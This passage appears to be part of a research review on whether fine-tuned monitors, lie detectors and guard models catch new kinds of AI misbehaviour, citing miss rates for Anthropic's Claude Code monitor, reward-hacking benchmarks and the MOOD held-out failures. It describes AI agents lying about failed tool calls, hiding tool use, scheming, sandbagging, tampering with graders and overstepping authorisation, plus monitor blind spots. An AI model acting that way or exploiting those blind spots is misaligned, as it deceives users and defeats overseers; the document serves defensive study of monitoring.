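Researchers had met a similar problem with LLM judges, language models that grade other models' answers. By 2023, several groups had fine-tuned small open models to replace GPT-4 as a judge and reported accuracy similar to GPT-4's on their own test sets. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) ran four of these judges on one another's tests. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to pick the better of two answers, Prometheus to grade one answer at a time, and Auto-J to do both.

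| Judge | JudgeLM test (accuracy) | PandaLM test (accuracy) | Prometheus test (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.6% | 29.0% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 (prompted) | 84.2% | 75.8% | 0.74 |

Prometheus beat GPT-4 at the task it was fine-tuned for, but its accuracy fell sharply when it had to choose between two answers. Much of that drop came from the unfamiliar format, since its accuracy on the JudgeLM test rose to 54% when it graded each answer separately and the grades were compared. GPT-4 also wrote the reference labels for the JudgeLM and Prometheus tests, which inflates its scores on them.

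The fine-tuned judges also relied on superficial qualities. When Huang and colleagues tested them on pairs where the worse answer was more fluent or more detailed, they chose the better answer 17% to 47% of the time, which is below chance, while GPT-4 did so 64% to 77% of the time. New instructions had little effect on the fine-tuned judges. Prompts asking Auto-J and Prometheus to check facts or toxicity gave roughly the same results as their original prompts, and JudgeLM and PandaLM kept their trained output format when told to explain their reasoning first.

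Huang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had turned each judge into a "task-specific classifier". They tested this by training DeBERTa, a language model about a twentieth the size of a 7B judge, on the same JudgeLM data. DeBERTa scored 81.3% and the 7B judge scored 82.4%, so the larger model's general abilities had added almost nothing. The two models' verdicts also matched each other much more closely than they matched GPT-4's.

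This explains why a fine-tuned monitor might ignore a description of a new kind of misbehaviour. But Huang and colleagues compared the judges with GPT-4, a far stronger model, rather than with the same models before training. Their results therefore show that the judges were narrow, but not that training made them worse.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, describe fine-tuned judges as often preferred because they can match larger prompted models at a smaller size and resist some common biases better. They trained three models as judges on answers from older, weaker generators and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones, using mathematics problems with known solutions. Every judge did worse on the newer answers. Retraining on newer answers consistently improved the scores, so part of the drop came from outdated training data, though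 stronger models' mistakes may also be harder to spot. The judges also did worse on questions they had not seen in training. A developer who fine-tunes a monitor on today's agents may therefore have to retrain it for each new generation, even if the categories of misbehaviour stay the same.

### Liars' Bench and lies learned in training

Before the Gemma experiments, the main evidence on transfer between kinds of lie came from Liars' Bench, a test set that Kretschmar and colleagues introduced in 2025. It contains lies that models told because of a prompt and lies that they were trained to tell. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) recounts that two established types of trained detector performed near chance in many Liars' Bench settings. One type reads the model's internal activations. The other asks the model unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie and classifies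 the pattern of its answers.

*How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) tested a lie detector based on unrelated questions. It reported a mean AUROC of 0.99 on lies produced by instructions absent from the training data. On 52 role-play scenarios that gave the model a reason to lie but no instruction to, the AUROC was 0.76. The detector still did better than chance, but it performed much worse on lies that were less like its training data.

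Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute trained 13 models to hide something. Some fabricated academic citations and denied it, and others assumed the user was a woman but claimed not to know the user's gender. Three trained detectors had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that models were prompted to tell. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies the detector flags and the share of honest cases it passes, so chance is 0.5.) On the models trained to lie, the detectors' medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, while GPT-5.5 Pro, which had only a prompt and the transcript, scored 0.82.

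The comparison favours the prompted judge more than it should. Cooney and colleagues kept only the cases where the lying model's written reasoning revealed its true belief, and GPT-5.5 Pro could read that reasoning. They acknowledge that this partly explains its score. The trained detectors also had badly placed thresholds. One probe's balanced accuracy fell to 0.52 while its AUROC was still 0.75, so a better threshold would have raised its accuracy. None of the trained detectors was a fine-tuned LLM monitor. Both this study and Liars' Bench show that learned lie detection transfers poorly, but neither tests whether a monitor fine-tuned on text transfers as poorly.

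Prompted monitors can also depend on irrelevant features. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues trained detectors on numerical representations of text to recognise sandbagging. Recall was 89% when the deceptive and honest answers came from different models but 2% when they came from the same one, because the detectors had learned which model wrote the text. They found a related fault in trusted monitoring, where a model that developers trust rates how suspicious transcripts are. Its ratings correlated with whether the answer was wrong, with a magnitude of 0.66. Such a monitor would rate an agent that makes honest mistakes as suspicious and might miss one that sabotages its work without visible errors.

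### Monitors that laboratories use

Anthropic uses a prompted general model to monitor its coding agent, Claude Code. In auto mode, the agent works without asking the user to approve each step, and the monitor checks the riskier actions before they run. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the monitor is Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a fixed prompt that has slots for the systems a user trusts, the actions to block and the exceptions to allow. The prompt comes with more than twenty rules, covering actions such as deleting cloud storage or disabling logs, and users can add a rule by writing it down.

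The monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they could not lead the monitor to approve something dangerous. The monitor first runs a fast filter, which gives a one-token verdict and errs towards blocking. The same model then reasons about whatever the filter flagged.

| Stage | Benign actions blocked (10,000 real) | Overeager actions missed (52 real) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic) |
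|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The overeager actions are cases where an agent went beyond what a user had authorised while trying to help. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 of these cases, so its standard error is about five percentage points. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. A user who writes "clean up the PR", for instance, has not authorised the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

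That failure is a reasonable candidate for fine-tuning because it is a specific mistake and Anthropic has real examples of it, though perhaps too few. Anthropic reports no comparison with a fine-tuned version, so its choice shows that a prompted monitor is good enough to deploy, but not that it is better than a fine-tuned one.

OpenAI monitors its own agents with both trained classifiers and general models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, which are trained classifiers, as the first layer, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, with people responding at the end. OpenAI has also used reasoning models to find misbehaviour that nobody had listed in advance, based on how users respond in real-world use (Sheahan, 2026, *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*). Developers cannot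 collect labelled examples of a failure they have not yet discovered, which is one of the better reasons to keep a general model in the system.

### Cost and false alarms

A strong model is expensive to run on everything an agent does. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, describe METR's investigation of a hacking incident in which AI agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR, an independent evaluator, spent roughly $400,000 in API credits using AI to analyse the evidence. A company that monitors its agents continuously has to read far more than METR did for this one investigation.

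Anthropic's two stages reduce this cost without any fine-tuning. At an 8.5% false alarm rate, the filter sends about 850 of 10,000 benign actions to the slower stage, which then blocks only 40. To save money, Huang and colleagues used a fine-tuned judge for the half of cases where it was most confident and sent the rest to GPT-4. With JudgeLM as the judge, this combination averaged 77.5 across four tests, compared with 69.7 for JudgeLM alone and 78.9 for GPT-4 alone. The combination fails when the fine-tuned model is confident but wrong. If a monitor trained on insecure code confidently classifies a program written to cheat its tests as harmless, the stronger model will never check it.

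Fine-tuning may also reduce the false alarms that prompted monitors tend to raise. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, put misleading cues into questions and had a prompted monitor read the models' reasoning. The monitor often raised an alarm even when the model had resisted the cue. A monitor they trained on pairs of better and worse judgements gave the best balance of misses and false alarms on six of eight types of cue. But all eight types point to a wrong answer, so this is weak evidence about unrelated kinds of misbehaviour.

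### Noisy labels and a baseline near the ceiling

The lie labels are a more serious problem for the case against fine-tuning. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind has argued that evaluating a deception detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that they lack such examples. Noisy labels harm both the training and the testing of a fine-tuned monitor. If "lie" means something slightly different in each setting, a monitor that learns the meaning used in one setting will do badly in another, even if fine-tuning can teach a general concept when the labels are consistent.

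The noise in GPT-5's labels also makes Qwen's score harder to interpret. Hopkins and colleagues had a person check a small sample of the labels, and the person agreed with 53 of 65. If the disagreements fell evenly on lies and truths, a monitor that always gave the person's verdict would have an AUROC of only about 0.82 against GPT-5's labels. Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 or more. The small sample may overstate the noise, but Qwen may also classify lies by criteria similar to GPT-5's. One of the third-person prompts contained the definitions and rules that GPT-5 had used for labelling.

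Fine-tuning can add almost nothing to a baseline of 0.98. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned larger models such as Qwen3-235B and called the results inconclusive, partly for this reason. Their negative result comes from Gemma-3, a weaker family, so we can't infer from it how fine-tuning would affect the stronger models this view recommends.

A monitor with an AUROC close to 1 can still have room to improve at the low false alarm rates needed in deployment. If the scores for lies and for truths each follow a bell curve of the same width, an AUROC of 0.98 corresponds to a recall of about 72% at a 1% false alarm rate, and about 43% at 0.1%. Fine-tuning that halved the misses at the 1% rate, from 28% to 14%, would raise the AUROC only from 0.98 to 0.99.

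## The view that monitor training transfers and its failures can be repaired

Martin and Roger fine-tuned monitors on harmful requests about computer security and found that this made them better at detecting dangerous actions by AI agents, even though the training data contained no such actions. They also found two ways in which fine-tuning makes a monitor worse, and largely repaired both by adding ordinary instruction training afterward. If they are right, negative transfer comes mostly from how developers train monitors, and better training can avoid it.

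### A separate question for each task

The experiments used five datasets, each with its own written criteria.

| Dataset | Approximate size | What the monitor has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber harm | 50,000 | Is the user seeking help with a cyberattack or a similar harm? |
| Chemical harm | 50,000 | Is the user seeking help with chemical weapons? |
| ControlArena | 4,000 | Did an agent do something dangerous that nobody requested? |
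| Covert Reasoning | 1,500 | Does the reasoning contain hidden work on an unrelated task? |
| IMDB | 25,000 | Is this film review positive? |

In the ControlArena transcripts, agents work on coding tasks, and some also carry out a side task the user didn't ask for. Two of the four software environments supplied training data and the other two supplied test data. Covert Reasoning, from METR, contains reasoning about biology questions in which the model sometimes also solves a maths problem and tries to hide it. Martin and Roger removed transcripts where Claude Opus 4.5 couldn't see the maths even when it knew both problems, since no monitor could catch those. The film reviews are a deliberately unrelated task.

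The criteria are detailed. The monitor uses the cyber prompt to decide whether to block a request, and the prompt includes a list of things to allow, such as testing a client's security with permission. The ControlArena prompt covers side tasks, sabotage and evasion of oversight, and the monitor must compare what the user requested with what the agent did and reported. A monitor that moves from the cyber dataset to ControlArena therefore has to judge an agent's conduct instead of a user's intentions. The general audit prompt in *AutoMonitor-Bench* included no such criteria.

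### How much of the gain carried over

Training Qwen3 on cyber harm produced 75% of the improvement over the untrained model that training it directly on ControlArena did. For example, if the untrained model's AUROC were 0.70 and direct training raised it to 0.90, training on cyber harm would raise it to 0.85. Of the other datasets, cyber harm is the closest to ControlArena, and training on it transferred best.

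The monitor trained on film reviews did surprisingly well on Covert Reasoning. Martin and Roger say this is partly because the untrained model was very poorly calibrated on that dataset, meaning its probabilities were a bad guide to how often it was right. Film reviews contain nothing about hidden reasoning, so some of the gain in these experiments probably comes from practice at giving one-token verdicts rather than from learning about misbehaviour.

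Developers often have a few examples of the behaviour they care about and many examples of something related. To test this case, Martin and Roger kept the ControlArena training data fixed and added increasing amounts of cyber data, pairing each dataset with its matching prompt. Performance on ControlArena and Covert Reasoning was still improving at 14 cyber examples per ControlArena example. They had expected that such a lopsided mixture might produce little more than a cyber classifier. The confidence intervals on ControlArena are about 0.04 wide, so the upward trend is more reliable than the change at any single step.

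Resistance to prompt injection also carried over. A prompt injection is text planted in a transcript to trick the model that reads it. Monitors trained on cyber requests with injections in the user's message became harder to fool with similar injections in an agent's messages. The gains also remained when the prompt was paraphrased and when "yes" and "no" replaced "1" and "0", so the monitors had not just memorised a format.

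Martin and Roger chose the learning rate that gave the best ControlArena test results when they trained on ControlArena itself. This favours the ceiling, and a rate tuned for cyber data might have closed more than 75% of the gap.

### Overflow and sticking

Martin and Roger say both failures happen because the model works out its task from the training data and stops relying on the prompt.

In overflow, the monitor flags more than the prompt describes. The model trained to judge whether a conversation is a cyberattack learned to detect harm in general, so it also began to flag chemical harms and misinformation, even though the prompt still covered only cyberattacks.

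Overflow is a mistake only when the prompt is narrow. If the prompt covered any kind of harm, it would count as successful transfer. This makes the 75% result harder to interpret, because a monitor could do well on ControlArena by flagging anything that looks harmful, without closely following the new criteria. The benign transcripts show agents doing their assigned coding work, so such a monitor would rarely flag them by mistake.

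Sticking happens when the prompt changes but the transcripts look like the training data. Martin and Roger took a model trained to classify harm, showed it conversations like those it was trained on and asked, "Is the user French?" The model had answered this correctly before training, but afterwards it kept answering yes for the harmful conversations.

Sticking is the more serious problem for a general monitor. A developer might train a monitor to find security holes in code, then write a new prompt for detecting code that cheats its tests. Because the transcripts would resemble those it was trained on, the monitor might keep looking for security holes. Something like this could explain why the insecure-code monitor in *AutoMonitor-Bench* missed so much gaming in code. However, that monitor's prompt never changed, so the cases differ.

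Standard tests may not reveal the problem. On IFEval, a common test of instruction following, the 8B model scored 0.854 before training on 42,000 cyber examples and 0.856 after. A developer who checked only that score would conclude that the model followed instructions as well as before.

### Repair by instruction training

To repair this, Martin and Roger also trained the model on general instructions from a public dataset, Dolci-Instruct-SFT, so that it would keep following its prompt. After this training, the cyber monitor largely stopped flagging other harms, and the model asked about French users mostly stopped answering the question it was originally trained on. Performance on the original classification task fell only slightly, so the repair did not work by erasing what the monitor had learned.

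The order of training matters because training software usually averages the loss over every token the model has to predict in a batch. A classification example has one such token, the verdict, while the instruction examples had about 4,000 each. The main experiment used 3,000 classification examples and 200,000 instruction examples, which made 3,000 verdicts and about 800 million instruction tokens. If a developer shuffles the two together, verdicts make up roughly one in 267,000 of the predicted tokens, and training hardly adjusts the model to get them right.

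Martin and Roger avoided this by finishing the classification training before starting the instruction training. At all three model sizes, this worked about as well as classification training alone, while shuffling the two together lost much of the benefit. Multiplying the classification loss by 125 in a mixed run also helped. As the amount of instruction data grew, the 235B model kept more of the gain from classifying first than the 8B model did, but the larger model was too expensive for repeated runs.

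The instruction data would change a model less than a developer's normally would, so the classification gains were more likely to survive. Martin and Roger discarded the original answers, which came from GPT models, and had Qwen3 write new ones. Training a model on its own answers changes it less than training it on another model's. They did this to keep a new writing style from confounding the comparison, and they note that it somewhat resembles the reinforcement learning that many models go through.

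The evidence for the repair is also narrower than the evidence for transfer. It covers prompts that the monitor had stopped following, such as the one about French users. Nobody has yet tried the repair on a monitor that missed more specification gaming after training on insecure code, where it would matter most.

### Gains in reasoning and summaries

Single-token training also helped when the monitor reasoned before answering. Training Qwen3-8B on single-token cyber verdicts raised its AUROC in reasoning mode from 0.84 to 0.94, although the training included no reasoning. Further tests suggest two causes. The untrained model detected an agent's side task in only some attempts, while the trained model detected it in almost every attempt. The trained model also gave a higher suspicion score once it had detected the side task. Scores for benign transcripts rose slightly but stayed well below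 50 out of 100.

Martin and Roger compared single-token training with reinforcement learning, in which the model reasons, gives a score and earns a reward if the score falls on the correct side of 50. Single-token training did about as well, and the best monitor came from single-token training followed by reinforcement learning. Martin and Roger had not tuned the reinforcement learning carefully, so the comparison does not show that single-token training, which takes less compute, can replace it.

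The same effect allows training without true labels. A model labels transcripts in its slower reasoning mode, trains to give those labels as one-token verdicts, then labels the transcripts again. After five rounds, the monitor performed nearly as well as one trained on the true labels.

When asked to summarise transcripts of dangerous actions, the cyber-trained model also described the actions as suspicious more often than before training, though it mentioned them about as often. Training on ControlArena itself increased both rates. Cyber training therefore seems to have changed how the model judged actions more than whether it noticed them.

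All these results come from a few tasks, and nearly all come from Qwen3 models. On GPT-OSS-20B, a model that always reasons, the gains in reasoning mode were small and inconsistent.

### Reward hacking with whole sources held out

A larger set of sources gives a less uniform picture. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, combined eleven public datasets of reward hacking, which they define as satisfying an evaluation signal without completing the intended task. The collection has 92,761 rows in six categories:

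- output style gaming, such as padding an answer to raise its score
- sycophancy
- evaluation gaming, such as hard-coding the expected outputs
- environment exploitation, such as changing a timeout so that a test passes
- reward tampering, where a model rewrites the code that grades it
- deception

They first tested prompted models on 5,021 transcripts from six of the sources. Pooled AUROC ranks all the transcripts together, while the average per source gives each dataset equal weight.

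| Prompted model | Pooled AUROC | Average AUROC per source | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 0.943 | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 0.951 | 2.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.960 | 0.938 | 9.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 0.933 | 6.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 0.891 | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 0.857 | 35.3% |

Grok's results leave out one source, METR's MALT, because the provider withdrew the model before the tests were finished. The four strongest models with full results were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE than on the other sources. MALT and TRACE are the two sources with long agent transcripts, which are the most similar to what a deployed monitor would read.

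The best way to present a transcript varied between monitors. Removing the suspect model's reasoning from the transcript raised the AUROC of a Qwen3.5-4B monitor from 0.779 to 0.849 but lowered Qwen 3.5 Flash's from 0.977 to 0.950 on a smaller set.

Quan and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to answer YES or NO in a single token. They trained it on five of the six sources and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each source with three random seeds.

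| Held-out source | Main categories | Untrained AUROC | Fine-tuned AUROC | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown-Code | Reward tampering | 0.969 | 0.999 | +0.030 |
| Jozdien realistic hacks | Style and evaluation gaming | 0.745 | 0.984 | +0.239 |
| Matonski prompts | Evaluation gaming | 0.977 | 0.982 | +0.005 |
| MALT | Deception | 0.881 | 0.937 | +0.056 |
| TRACE | Evaluation gaming, environment exploitation | 0.716 | 0.742 | +0.026 |
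| School of Reward Hacks | Style and evaluation gaming | 0.869 | 0.729 | −0.140 |

Fine-tuning helped on five of the six sources and raised the average from 0.859 to 0.895. Without the Jozdien result, however, the average would have fallen slightly. The gains on the Matonski prompts and TRACE are about the size of the variation between seeds, or smaller. The loss on School of Reward Hacks is two and a half times that variation, so it is probably real.

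Each test holds out a source, not a category of misbehaviour, so most of them do not show whether a monitor can recognise a new kind. Two come closer. Of the six sources, only Countdown-Code contains reward tampering and only MALT contains deception, so holding out either one also removed that category from training. AUROC rose in both cases. The monitor did worst on School of Reward Hacks, which consists of short tasks whose prompts state a flawed scoring rule, even though the Jozdien set kept both of its categories in the training data.

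This result suggests that some failures blamed on a new category may come from the dataset that contains it. It doesn't prove that new categories are easy to detect, because the untrained model already scored near the maximum on Countdown-Code, and tampering with a grader resembles the test modification that TRACE left in the training set.

The format of the transcript made an even larger difference. Quan and colleagues also trained one monitor on open-ended responses and another on multiple-choice answers. Each scored above 0.99 on its own format. On the other format, training lowered the open-ended monitor's score from 0.587 to 0.445 and the multiple-choice monitor's from 0.783 to 0.492. Neither monitor ranked transcripts in the other format better than chance.

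Fine-tuning could make the monitor's probabilities worse even where it improved the ranking. The log loss, which the training minimises, rose from 0.550 to 1.373 when averaged over the held-out sources. Fine-tuning had made the monitor far more confident in some of its mistakes. On the Matonski prompts, AUROC rose slightly while accuracy at the fixed threshold fell from 93% to 83%. Whether fine-tuning caused negative transfer on average depends on which of these measures a developer cares about.

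### Reinforcement learning on the failed source

Quan and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on School of Reward Hacks, again leaving that source out of training. For each training transcript, the model wrote eight answers, each with some reasoning and a probability p that the transcript showed reward hacking. With y equal to 1 for a hack and 0 for a clean transcript, the reward was

1 − (p − y)²

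Assigning a real hack a probability of 0.8 scores 0.96, and assigning it 0.2 scores 0.36. Training then made the model more likely to write answers that scored above the average of their group of eight.

AUROC on School of Reward Hacks rose from 0.862 to 0.879. The drop seen after single-token training did not recur, but the gain was not statistically significant and came from a single run. The model often ran out of space before giving a probability, and the researchers scored those cases as 0.5. The share of usable answers rose from 61% to 68%, which could raise AUROC even if the model's judgement did not improve.

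The run also improved the monitor only slightly on the sources it was trained on, raising AUROC from 0.679 to 0.714. Training that changes a monitor so little is unlikely to damage it, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning can deliver a large gain without the loss. Quan and colleagues present the run as a case study.

### Guard models that read a policy

Makers of guard models have relied on a similar idea since 2023. If every training example comes with a written policy, the model might learn to apply whatever policy a developer supplies later.

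Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, fine-tuned a 7B Llama 2 model on about 10,500 labelled prompts and responses, three quarters of the set they had collected. They used only one policy, with six categories such as violence and criminal planning, but varied how much of it appeared in the prompt. Sometimes they deleted categories that a conversation did not violate, and sometimes they deleted the category it did violate and changed the label from unsafe to safe. The same conversation could then have either label, so the model had to read the prompt to label it correctly, and training itself discouraged it from sticking to the full policy regardless of the prompt.

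On OpenAI's moderation test set, which follows a different policy from Llama Guard's, Llama Guard scored an AUPRC of 0.837 with its own categories in the prompt and 0.847 with OpenAI's. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision (the share of flags that are correct) against recall (the share of harmful items that are flagged). Adding a few examples to the prompt raised the score to 0.872. The new policy text alone added only 0.010, so most of the performance came from a general notion of harm that the two policies share.

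Inan and colleagues also checked whether training on one policy makes another easier to learn. They fine-tuned Llama Guard and the original Llama 2 on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with its own definition of toxicity. With 20% of the data, Llama Guard did about as well as Llama 2 did with all of it. This is good evidence of transfer, although the method requires some labelled examples of the new category, which a developer may not have.

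The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes guard models trained on 1.19 million examples under a single built-in policy. To allow for disagreement about what counts as unsafe, the team trained models on different ratios of safe to unsafe examples and labelled conversations "controversial" when those models disagreed. Developers can treat controversial conversations as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On OpenAI's moderation set, the 4B model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 68.3 in strict mode and 80.7 in loose mode. On Aegis, which has stricter labels, it was 90.8 in strict mode and 76.3 in loose mode. Switching modes changes how tolerant the guard is, but it doesn't let developers describe a new kind of misbehaviour.

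OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reasons from a policy that the developer supplies. In a technical report, *Performance and baseline evaluations* (2025), OpenAI compares it with gpt-oss, the model it was fine-tuned from. On an internal test that required classifying each text correctly under several policies at once, the larger version succeeded 46.3% of the time, against 32.5% for the original gpt-oss-120b and 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI doesn't say whether those policies were new to the model, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with them. OpenAI also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better on a particular risk.

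### Tests on unseen policies

*DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) trained guard models on 40,000 policies assembled from about 5,000 rules. The test set has 543 conversations, and none of its rules appear in training. On this set, Llama Guard 3 scored an F1 of only 13.1%, although its developers intended it to accept custom categories. The 8B DynaGuard model did better than GPT-4o-mini. These results support training on many different policies, but Hoover and colleagues built both sets, and many of the rules concern how a business chatbot should behave.

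*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from another team, was much harder. It has 3,000 policies for 1,000 conversations, and guards must name every rule that a conversation breaks. At the easiest level, the rules are independent. The middle level adds exceptions and conditions, and the hardest rewrites the policy in terms of invented concepts. The table shows how often each model named exactly the right set of rules.

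| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| DynaGuard-8B, one rule at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

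Exact match is a strict test. The easiest policies have about 16 rules, so a model that judged each rule correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole set right only 44% of the time. DynaGuard's scores are poor even allowing for this. Its training on 40,000 policies did not carry over to policies of a different style, much as the Qwen3.5-4B monitor's training on five sources did not carry over to School of Reward Hacks.

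The largest improvement came when Zhang and colleagues asked gpt-oss-safeguard about one rule at a time, along with any exceptions to it. Exact matches at the middle level rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. Much of the guard's difficulty had been in combining the rules, not in understanding each one. This method takes more compute, since the guard reads the conversation once for every rule. It also helped little with invented concepts, where the guard could not rely on familiar ideas of harm.

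Some guards may hardly use the policy. *LPG* (2026) reports that changing the rule that an unsafe conversation violates does not change existing guards' verdicts. This is similar to the sticking that Martin and Roger found, and it would make adding a new category to the prompt almost useless.

Adding more policies to the training data does not reliably solve this. In *UniGuard* (2026), a small guard trained with written policies improved from 64.8 to 70.3 on a test whose policies came from the same domain as its training policies. It barely improved on two other benchmarks, including the DynaGuard test set.

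## The view that no training set covers the next failure, so unfamiliar cases should be flagged

If more varied training data doesn't reliably prepare a monitor for new failures, developers could also flag conversations unlike the training data. Feng and colleagues proposed this in May 2026, combining a guard model with a novelty detector, which scores how much a conversation differs from the training data. Suppose a guard model was trained only on successful calls to tools, which are functions the assistant can run, such as a calendar. It may miss an assistant's lie about a failed call, but a novelty detector could still flag the conversation as unusual.

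### Withholding seven kinds of failure

Testing this idea requires failures that the monitor has never seen. Commercial guard models are a poor choice because their makers train them on large safety datasets, which may already contain the test failures. Even a newly discovered failure would probably be included in the training data for the next generation of guard models. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on a restricted dataset and withheld seven known kinds of failure for testing. They call the benchmark MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

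The guard models learn from 85,164 labelled conversations. The prompts come from HH-RLHF, which also supplied part of *AutoMonitor-Bench*. A language model answered each prompt with a specified level of harmful intent, and a judge model scored how harmful the answer was, so the labels don't depend on crowdworkers' preferences.

| Held-out failure | What the assistant does | Test conversations | Apparent matches in guard training data |
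|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Answers a harmful request disguised by a code, a fictional setting or irrelevant text | 583 | 2.9% |
| Missing tools | Pretends that a tool exists or that a failed call succeeded | 1,458 | 1.4% |
| Hidden tool use | Makes a tool call nobody asked for and conceals it | 1,488 | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | Writes a program with a security hole | 1,998 | 0.6% |
| Scheming | Plans harm in its reasoning while trying to avoid detection | 1,006 | 0.4% |
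| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user and endorses whatever they believe | 2,203 | 0.3% |
| Controlling replies | Subtly steers the user into damaging behaviour | 1,499 | 7.8% |

In one missing-tools conversation, the user asks for a gym playlist, the tool returns an error, and the assistant says the playlist is ready. In a case of hidden tool use, the user asks whether 17 is prime, and the assistant emails out the user's conversation log and profile data before answering.

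The last column comes from the leakage audit, in which a judge model looked for each failure in samples of the data. At least 92.8% of every test set matched the description of its failure. In the training data, controlling replies had an unusually high match rate of 7.8%, which would be about 6,600 conversations in the full set. Feng and colleagues attribute most of the training matches to judge errors, but the only errors they print are test conversations that the judge failed to match, which don't show that the training matches were mistaken. The guard model also caught controlling replies far more often than any other held-out failure, and similar examples in its training data may be part of the reason.

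### Recall on the withheld failures

The table gives recall for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with nine billion parameters. The threshold lets each monitor flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, or about 22 of the 2,160 in the test set.

| Test set | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
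| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling replies | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Mean of the seven held-out failures | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

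Feng and colleagues report an average recall of 38.8% for the guard alone and 45.7% with both detectors. Those averages include the familiar unsafe conversations, so they overstate how well the monitors handle new failures. On the seven held-out failures, mean recall is 31.3% for the guard alone and 39.2% with both detectors.

The guard model did worst on tool calls and code, where it caught almost nothing. Those cases differ from the training data in format as well as in the type of failure. It caught between 37% and 83% of the scheming, sycophancy and controlling replies, where the prompts come from the same collection as the training prompts and only the assistant's answer is unusual. As with the reward-hacking sources that Quan and colleagues held out, the results can't fully separate the effect of a new category from the effect of a new kind of transcript.

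MOOD has no clean comparison with the same model before safety training, so these low scores are not evidence of negative transfer either. The closest comparison is an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B that saw no specialised safety data and rated conversations against a written set of principles. It caught 14.7% of hidden tool use, compared with the guard's 2.8%, but only 10.7% of scheming, compared with the guard's 37.1%. This prompted monitor is too fragile a baseline to show how much the guard training reduced detection, because it sometimes gave safe conversations very bad ratings, which forced the threshold to an extreme. With the five other base models, its recall was zero on every test set.

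### How the novelty detectors work

For the perplexity detector, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to predict entire safe conversations, including the user's messages. Given a new conversation of N tokens, the model assigns each token a probability p based on the tokens before it. Perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log p)

A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A conversation unlike the training data should have a higher perplexity.

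The other detector uses the guard model's internal activations. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, developed the method for image classifiers. In one test that kept 95% of familiar images, it raised the share of unfamiliar images detected from 45.6%, with an earlier method, to 90.9%. To adapt it, Feng and colleagues run safe training conversations through the guard model and record h, the list of activations in the final layer at the last token. They compute the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which captures how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new conversation is

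√((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

The inverse covariance makes the distance depend on how unusual a departure is, not just how large. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1. A shift of 5 in the first adds 0.25 to the squared distance, while the same shift in the second adds 25.

The final score is a weighted sum:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ · S_novelty(x)

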